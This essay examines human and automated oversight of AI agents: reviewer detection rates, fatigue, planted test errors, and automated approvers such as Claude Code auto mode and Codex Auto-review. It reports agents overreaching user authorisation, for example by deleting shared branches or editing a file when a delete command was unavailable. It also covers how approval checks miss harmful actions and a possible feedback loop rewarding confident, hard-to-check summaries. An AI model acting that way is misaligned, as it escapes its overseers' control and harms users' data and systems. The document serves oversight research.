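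These figures are only an illustration, because the administrator might do much better or much worse than Anthropic's testers. A request to delete an ordinary-looking folder may be harder to question than a clearly dangerous command, but she knows her company, and the harness could show her that somebody opened the folder yesterday.

### How a company can measure its own rate

The company can measure how many agent errors its administrator catches by planting errors among the requests she reviews. Every so often, the harness shows her a test request to delete a folder that people are using. It looks like any other request, but if she approves it, the harness records a miss, deletes nothing and shows her the agent's next real request as usual.

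Two rates come out of this:

*detection rate = planted errors refused ÷ planted errors shown*

*false alarm rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests shown*

The company needs both because an administrator who refused everything would have a perfect detection rate but delete no folders. In Yan's experiment, the people who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the unrequested actions, but also refused about 6% of those the task required.

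The planted errors should resemble mistakes the agent has made, which the company can collect from its logs. The company should calculate a separate catch rate for each kind of error, such as deleting a folder in use or emailing the wrong person. It should also record how many requests the administrator had answered that day before each planted error, to see whether she catches fewer errors as she answers more requests.

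A handful of tests won't reliably measure how many errors a reviewer catches. If she rejects 3 of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 15%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. If she rejects 30 of 200, the range narrows to about 10% to 21%.

However, if one request in 20 is a planted error, an administrator will see errors far more often than in real work, and people notice common errors more readily than rare ones. If the company instead plants one error in every 200 requests, it needs 40,000 requests to run 200 tests. Ten administrators who each answered 100 requests a day would need 40 working days to answer them all. A small company may have to accept a rough estimate, and treat it as optimistic if planted errors are more frequent than real ones.

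The administrators should know that tests happen, but not when. Telling them is fairer, but it may also make them more suspicious than usual, which is another reason to treat the measured rate as a likely overestimate. Asking them how carefully they check would measure only perceived oversight, while counting their clicks or timing their decisions would measure behavioural oversight.

The company can check its result against real errors by having an independent reviewer re-examine a random sample of approved deletions. The detection rate will look too high unless the reviewer has information the administrator lacked, such as confirmation from the folder's owner.

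An approval rate can't replace any of this because it combines three unknown quantities:

*refusal rate = (share of bad requests × detection rate) + (share of harmless requests × false alarm rate)*

The approval rate is the share of the agent's actions that the reviewer does not reject. It can rise because the agent makes fewer mistakes, the reviewer misses more of them, or she raises fewer false alarms.

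Two hypothetical administrators each review the 400 deletions. The first refuses only the six wrong ones, so she approves 98.5%. The second catches 13.6% of wrong deletions and mistakenly refuses 0.5% of the harmless ones, so on average she approves 99.3%. Their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the first saves all six folders while the second usually saves one or none.

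## Keeping reviewers effective

A company that has measured its administrator's detection rate also has to keep it from falling. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it is likely to fall, because overseeing agents wears down the abilities a person needs to oversee them.

Bainbridge pointed out that people lose skills they no longer practise. Someone who learns the job with an agent may never acquire those skills. The agent also produces more text than an administrator can read, so she starts to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent or cites sources.

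### What they show and what they conjecture

Mitchell and colleagues review other people's research. They cite an observational study in which doctors lost skill after using AI in colonoscopies, brain recordings from people who wrote essays with a language model, and first-hand accounts from people who find checking an agent's work dull. This is reasonable evidence that people can lose skills when they rely on automation.

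This evidence is weaker support for the claim that overseeing agents has the same effect, because the doctors and essay writers were getting help with their own work. An observational study also can't rule out other causes. A direct test would measure how well the same reviewers catch planted errors before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with people who had done other work. Mitchell and colleagues describe no such test. The GitHub records come closest, but they can't be used to distinguish carelessness from justified trust.

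The second part of their argument is a conjecture about training. Suppose the storage agent can describe its 400 deletions in one confident sentence or a list that marks six of them as doubtful. A tired administrator approves the sentence at once and sends the list back with questions. If the supplier counts approvals as successes and trains the model on them, the next version will write more confident sentences, even if nobody intends this. These are harder to check, so she approves still more readily.

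Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop. Developers train models on human feedback, and people tend to prefer models that flatter them, but nobody has shown that enough approvals from tired reviewers reach the training data to change how an agent behaves. The researchers suggest checking whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

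*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that do AI safety research. Training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones that reviewers miss. This too is an argument, not an experimental result. A supplier can reduce the risk by independently checking a sample of approvals before training on them.

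### Three objections

People seem able to adapt to supervising agents, at least to some extent, when they get feedback. In the silent-defect experiment, participants fixed more defects after they had seen the results of their first three programs. Mitchell and colleagues dispute the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people a document to judge, whereas people supervising an agent have to authorise an action within a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference between judging a document and authorising an action is real and makes supervision harder, but it doesn't show that people can't get better at it.

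Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that an explanation helps only reviewers who are still reading critically, and that it can increase misplaced trust. No interface can fix the fatigue of a long session either.

The third is that more reliable models will make human oversight unnecessary. They answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety policies require oversight now. They also doubt that human feedback will correct the models, partly because developers increasingly train models on ratings from other models. That last point weakens the case for their own feedback loop, which depends on human approvals reaching the training data.

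### How many reviewers the work needs

A reviewer can be alert, skilled and well informed and still not have enough time. Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each makes 20 requests an hour, and the harness sends one in ten to a person:

*50 × 20 ÷ 10 = 100 reviews an hour*

Reviewing 100 requests an hour at 2 minutes each takes 200 minutes of work, or 3.3 people working without breaks. If the company assigns only one person, she has 36 seconds for each request. If she takes 2 minutes instead, she finishes 30 an hour and the queue grows by 70. After eight hours, 560 requests are waiting, which is nearly 19 more hours of work. Her manager will probably notice the idle agents before he notices any errors she misses by hurrying.

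Four reviewers could keep up, but they would be busy 83% of the time. If requests arrived at random and review times varied as in the earlier queueing calculation, the average request would wait about two minutes before anyone looked at it.

### Sending people fewer requests

The cheapest remedy is to send reviewers fewer, better-chosen requests. If the harness referred one request in twenty instead of one in ten, the same company would need 1.7 reviewers.

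Airport security offers some evidence that a slower pace helps. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study of professional screeners, some of whom worked for up to an hour at a time. They detected fewer threats as a session went on only when they inspected many images a minute. An earlier study it cites, by Meuter and Lacherez, found a similar drop, of two percentage points, when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute.

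Choosing well which requests to send for review also makes bad ones more common among those reviewed. In the earlier signal-detection example, an administrator who tried to make as few errors as possible caught about one of the 6 bad deletions among 400 requests. Suppose a fixed rule sends her only 40 of the 400, including 5 of the 6 bad ones. One request in eight is now bad, so it makes sense for her to object more readily, and the same formula predicts she will catch two or three. This assumes she can still tell good requests from bad ones as well as before, which may be optimistic if the rule picks out harmless folders that look suspicious.

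The drawback is that the sixth bad deletion goes ahead without anyone seeing it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need judgement, but they don't report a trial comparing the errors reviewers catch with the errors reviewers never see.

### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

A reviewer who records her own judgement first can't simply copy the agent's. This is an example of a **cognitive forcing function**, a step that makes someone think before continuing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these functions online with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

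Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make an initial decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion. They didn't significantly change overall accuracy, perhaps because people also followed good suggestions less often. They could still be worthwhile for a company whose agent's mistakes do far more harm than needless objections. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to think that deciding first works better than a short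 wait.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to supervising an agent. Its 214 participants used AI for writing tasks and reviewed the AI's plan as well as its draft. Asking people what the plan assumed reduced their overreliance on the AI the most, without increasing their mental workload. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, and asking both questions brought no further benefit. However, the participants were judging drafts rather than actions such as deleting files.

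No one appears to have tested either method on people approving an agent's actions. Deciding first is also hard to arrange at an approval gate. If the harness shows the administrator only the folders the agent wants to delete, she knows the agent's answer before she starts. The harness would have to mix in folders the agent wants to keep and ask her which ones people still use. If deciding first added a minute to each review, the company with 50 agents would need 5 reviewers instead of 3.3, not counting the time spent on the extra folders. It makes more sense for a few serious decisions than for all of them.

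### Planting test errors

Airports have long used planted threats to test baggage screeners. In **threat image projection**, the system adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat, and immediately learns whether it was a test. Airports use the results to measure performance, and hope that screeners who see more threats will miss fewer of the rare real ones.

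Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million threat image projection tests taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system added an image of a threat to 2.9% of bags. They compared screeners' scores with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

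The scores therefore reflect real skill, but a few tests aren't enough to judge anyone. While average scores stayed below 90%, it took about 100 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in scores came from real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues advise at least 0.8 for decisions about an individual, such as sending a screener for retraining, which took an average of 214 tests. An administrator who answered 100 requests a day, with errors planted at the airport's rate, would need about 35 working days to reach 100 tests and 74 to reach 214. These estimates assume that administrators differ from one another as much as the screeners did.

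Screeners scored higher on planted images than in covert tests, so their scores overstated how many real threats they would find. Scores also rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they learned to recognise the stored images.

Some planted images are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. By their ratings, 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a threat where no terrorist would hide it. A screener who learns to spot these flaws may be no better at finding a real gun.

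Feedback can mislead people too. When a screener presses the button and learns that the image wasn't a test, she may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Similarly, an administrator who refuses a deletion and learns that it wasn't planted as a test might decide it was harmless. The harness should hold the deletion until she has checked it.

The airport had no comparison group working without planted images, so its data can't show whether planting them helps screeners catch more real threats. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in agents' output and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. They don't report testing whether this improves oversight of agents.

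### Breaks and rotation

Under European rules, a screener may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, then must take a 10-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint.

The evidence that regular breaks improve detection is weak. In a laboratory test that Buser describes, 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour. Those who took a 10-minute break every 20 minutes detected threats no better than those who worked straight through, though they reported less distress. In a field study, people who worked longer sessions didn't report more distress, but they could stop whenever they felt tired. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

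Baggage screeners have to make a decision on every bag, much as an administrator has to decide on every request at an approval gate. Breaks may be more useful to someone watching agents live, because the vigilance decrement mainly affects signals that disappear quickly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation and shifts for people who oversee agents, but cite no trial of these measures in agent oversight.

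If reviewers rested for 10 minutes after every 20 minutes of reviewing, the company with 50 agents would need 5 reviewers. Rotation costs less, because reviewers do other useful work between reviewing periods.

### Practice without the agent

Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers to do the underlying job regularly without AI. The storage administrator might identify one department's unused folders herself each month. Comparing her list with the agent's would also give the company an independent check on the agent.

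Practising the job without the agent is a sensible response to the loss of skill, but it has not been tested on people who supervise agents, and nobody knows how much practice would be enough. Working without the agent is slow, and a manager who bought it to save time may cancel the practice first when work piles up. People who have never done the job without an agent will need training before they have any skill to maintain.

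### A second reviewer, and one with nothing to gain

Mitchell and colleagues suggest having another person also review consequential actions. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch about 25%. In the company with 50 agents, reviewing everything twice would take 6.7 people, while reviewing everything once and only the riskiest tenth again would take 3.7. The second reviewer should answer without seeing the first one's decision, because people are more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own.

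Adding a second reviewer helps little if both reviewers gain from approving the action. A storage manager whose bonus depends on freeing space shouldn't approve deletions, and neither should anyone whose work stops until the agent finishes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the role of approving an action from the role that benefits from it, and removing targets that reward speed over scrutiny. The user of a coding agent usually both wants the program finished and approves each step. Separating these roles means bringing in someone else, who will know less about the job and may refuse too much because delays don't affect him.

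Both proposals are plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues report no results from trying either on agents. Unlike a prompt to think harder, role separation doesn't depend on how alert the reviewer is, an advantage if her judgement is already slipping.

### Side effects

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies look for reviewer fatigue by tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that a company could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. European rules already require extra training for airport screeners who score too low on tests, and Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

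When scores have consequences, reviewers have a reason to work on the score instead of the task. An administrator judged only by her detection rate can raise it by refusing almost every request. If the company judges her by how long she spends on each request, she can leave the window open while she does something else. Economists call this Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

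People may also resist the remedies that work. In the meal experiment, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following wrong suggestions. In Ghosh and colleagues' study of AI plans, people considered the less effective question more helpful. A company that chooses the design its reviewers prefer may therefore end up with a less effective one.

An organisation can still make effective measures easier for reviewers to accept by limiting them to serious decisions and telling reviewers in advance what is recorded and who will see the records. It could also use test results mainly to compare designs across a group, which takes fewer tests per person than judging individuals. If a missed test leads to a break rather than a reprimand, reviewers have less reason to learn how to recognise the tests.

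## Handing approval to an automated check

To reduce its reviewers' workload, a company can also send most requests to an **automated approver**, a program, often a second model, that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code, called auto mode, as an optional preview in March 2026. In this mode, Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf" (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*).

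Since August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another setting. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would make the same change the next week on the same plans. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

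### How auto mode decides

The harness applies fixed rules first. If the user or her employer has written a rule that forbids an action or requires a prompt, the harness normally follows it. Narrow rules that allow an action still apply, but auto mode ignores very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program. The harness then lets the agent read files and make most edits inside the project folder. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands that change something, goes to a second model.

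That model receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent has requested. The harness removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the model to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check did worse on overreaching actions when it received both the explanations and the results.

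The check has two stages. The model first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it then reasons through the same request before deciding.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. If the check returns no verdict, the action doesn't run. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask, in which case the agent skips the blocked action and carries on with the rest of the job.

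If the storage agent ran under auto mode, the default rules would probably block it at first, because they cover mass deletion in cloud storage. Suppose the administrator then pastes in the agent's list of 400 folders and approves their deletion. The check can confirm that each request matches her list, but it can't recognise the six folders in use, because the harness withholds the results that show when somebody last opened each folder. The company could write a small program that passes those dates to the check, but it would first have to realise that they matter.

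### The error rates from March

Anthropic published three error rates in March, each from a different set of actions:

| What Anthropic measured | Actions tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in its employees' real work | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

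An overreaching action is an agent's attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. In one example, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project), and the agent tries to delete the shared copies as well as the user's own. The synthetic leaks were invented attempts to send confidential data somewhere it shouldn't go.

The second stage makes the check much less disruptive but somewhat less safe. Out of 1,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block 85, while both stages together would block 4. But the share of overreaching actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17%.

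The 17% is about 9 misses in 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to notice. Anthropic measured all three rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the check. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, so the figures describe an earlier version of the check.

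In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

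### Harm that the request doesn't reveal

Independent researchers have found two kinds of dangerous action that auto mode handles badly. One is an action that the harness never sends to the check. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "stale" jobs on a computer cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 115 of the 142 that were unsafe (81%).

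Fifty-one of the 115 were edits to files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them instead. Anthropic still exempts most edits in the project folder from the automated check because programmers can review and reverse them with version control. That is reasonable for program code but not for a file that controls a live system.

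Even among the actions the check did review, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues caution that these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The results show how well the check handles vague instructions and similar names, not how often it fails in ordinary work.

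The check also struggles when the danger is in the program that a command runs, as with `python3 setup.py`. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?* with 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a harmful program. With auto mode's usual check, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. That fell to 6.9% with a check that runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, gives a second model a short report of what changed, and keeps or discards the result. Both checks used an OpenAI model and the agent was a third company's, so the experiment measures the value of better information, not the performance of Anthropic's own models.

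The report of effects also reduced needless blocking. Wu and colleagues paired each harmful program with a harmless one that ran from an identical command. In their own system, the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report and 1% with it. But this method works only for effects that a copy can contain, so it can't check an action such as sending an email.

Withholding the agent's explanations also has a drawback, because the check then has to assess an action without the agent's reasons for it. *Intent Contracts* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the agent states its goal, quotes the user's exact words and states the limits of the step. A small trusted model decides what the user authorised and writes the tool call itself. The quotation proves only that the user said those words, so the small model still has to judge whether they cover the action. Auto mode made most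 of its mistakes on that judgement.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex runs in a sandbox, a set of limits on file and network access that the operating system enforces. When an action would exceed those limits, a separate agent decides whether to allow it, instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits stay the same.

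| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading files, most edits in the project folder, and actions that narrow rules allow | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules allow |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, project instructions and requested actions | The user's messages, requested actions, the agent's visible messages and relevant results |
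| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| How it starts | On by default in recent versions | The user or employer turns it on |

Codex's reviewer can also look things up, though it rarely does, so in principle it could find out that somebody opened a folder yesterday. But it receives the agent's own account of the work, which Anthropic removes because it can lead to bad decisions.

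When an automated check refuses an action, the user's approval isn't always enough to let it run. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the automated reviewer checks it again and can refuse it again. In Claude Code, the user's approval has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, and for some blocked actions the user has to leave auto mode and answer an ordinary prompt.

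In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. The agent found another way to proceed after 4 of the 7 refusals, so it stopped to ask a person only 3 times.

The reviewer refused 90.3% of the synthetic overreaching actions in OpenAI's tests. This rate can't be compared directly with that of Anthropic's check, because the two companies used different test cases. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks actions users would allow, but it is weak evidence of safety, because users approve nearly everything.

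*Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, as of May, Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default. *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, also by Vaughan, describes an option added in August that sends them to Auto-review for a single session without changing the saved settings. OpenAI had updated the reviewer shortly before that release, so the April results may be out of date. Both companies worked to strengthen their checks after adversarial testing, and neither claims that its check can't be fooled.

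### Less harm in flagged sessions

In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, and included only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

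Auto mode may have caused some or all of that difference, but the comparison can't show how much because Anthropic didn't assign sessions to the two modes at random. Auto mode was optional in May and June, and in March Anthropic had told users that it was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. People who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for live databases and used auto mode for safer work. Serious harm would then have been more common in manual sessions even if the automated check had done nothing. The bias could also run the other way if people used auto mode for longer and more ambitious jobs.

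Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer than another when both are equally harmful. Suppose manual and auto mode each had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode.

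A randomised trial would largely remove these problems. Anthropic could randomly assign willing users to one mode or the other, then count the cases of serious harm across all their sessions. Differences in skill, caution and type of work would tend to even out between the groups.

### What remains for the person to decide

With an automated approver, a person is out of the loop for most actions. She may be on the loop if she is watching, but both companies designed these modes for long jobs that people leave running. She is back in the loop when repeated blocks or one of her own rules triggers a prompt.

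She can also set limits before the work starts, a form of control that Baum and Laux call anticipatory. An instruction in the conversation, such as "don't push", is weaker than a rule that the harness enforces. The check treats the instruction as a reason to block an action, but the harness may drop the message containing it when shortening a long conversation to save space.

Limits that a model has to interpret can also fail without anyone noticing. Yan built a program in which a model sorted tools into categories, such as deleting or spending money, so that users' rules could apply to them. The model labelled 10 clear tools the same way every time, but its labels for ambiguous ones could change between runs. Sometimes it was confident enough in an unstable label that the program didn't flag it for the user to check. A rule forbidding all deletions might therefore fail to block a tool that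 deletes things.

### Whether an unread prompt is worth keeping

Supporters of automated approval compare it with human review in practice. Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, while its automated check blocked 89%. Many users had already turned approval prompts off, and for them a check that misses 17% of overreaching actions is a clear improvement. The check's performance also didn't decline during long sessions. Inside Anthropic, it stopped an agent that was trying to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of processors.

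An automated check also leaves people more time for each decision. The company with 50 agents sent its reviewers 100 requests an hour. If an automated approver passed 3 in every 720 to a person, as in OpenAI's example, that person would get one about every two and a half hours and could investigate it properly.

Critics reply that a second model may share the agent's mistakes. By default, one Claude model checks another, and Vaughan notes that Codex's reviewer is from the same model family as its agent. If the agent takes "my old jobs" to include a colleague's, a similar model may read the words the same way. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with approvals. Shared mistakes could explain why Anthropic's check missed real overreaching actions three times as often as synthetic leaks, but leaks may also be easier to recognise. Shared mistakes can also affect more companies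 than one human reviewer's bad judgement, because thousands may rely on the same check.

This is a good reason to test a check on its own agent's errors, and perhaps to run the check on another supplier's model. It is a weaker reason to bring back routine approval prompts, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught very little of what the check had missed.

The critics' other objection is that no person decided whether to allow the action. If an administrator approves a harmful deletion, the company can ask what she knew and why she agreed, but if a model approves it, there may be no person who can explain the approval. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, a user who never saw the request isn't morally responsible for that action. The user may be responsible for choosing auto mode, but many users now start in it because Anthropic or their employer made it the default, and whoever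 did so never saw the request either.

Supporters of automated checks can argue that someone who approves a request without reading it barely makes a decision, but can still be blamed because the log names them. Recording the request as "approved by the check" is more honest. But when the affected person is owed reasons from somebody with the authority to change the outcome, the company needs a reviewer who has read the request.

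The choice also depends on how good the human reviewer is. Going by the March figures, a reviewer who catches more than 83% of overreaching actions protects the company better than the check did. Anthropic acknowledged that month that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. When it made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend combining their system with human review when the stakes are high.

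A user who starts in auto mode has to arrange that review herself. She can write a rule that always requires her approval before a deployment command, and the harness will apply it before the automated check. But the rule matches only the command as written, so an approval gate with its own login is still safer. Willison isn't convinced that auto mode can stop every malicious software package, and similarly wants to run agents without access to the data and tools that could do harm.
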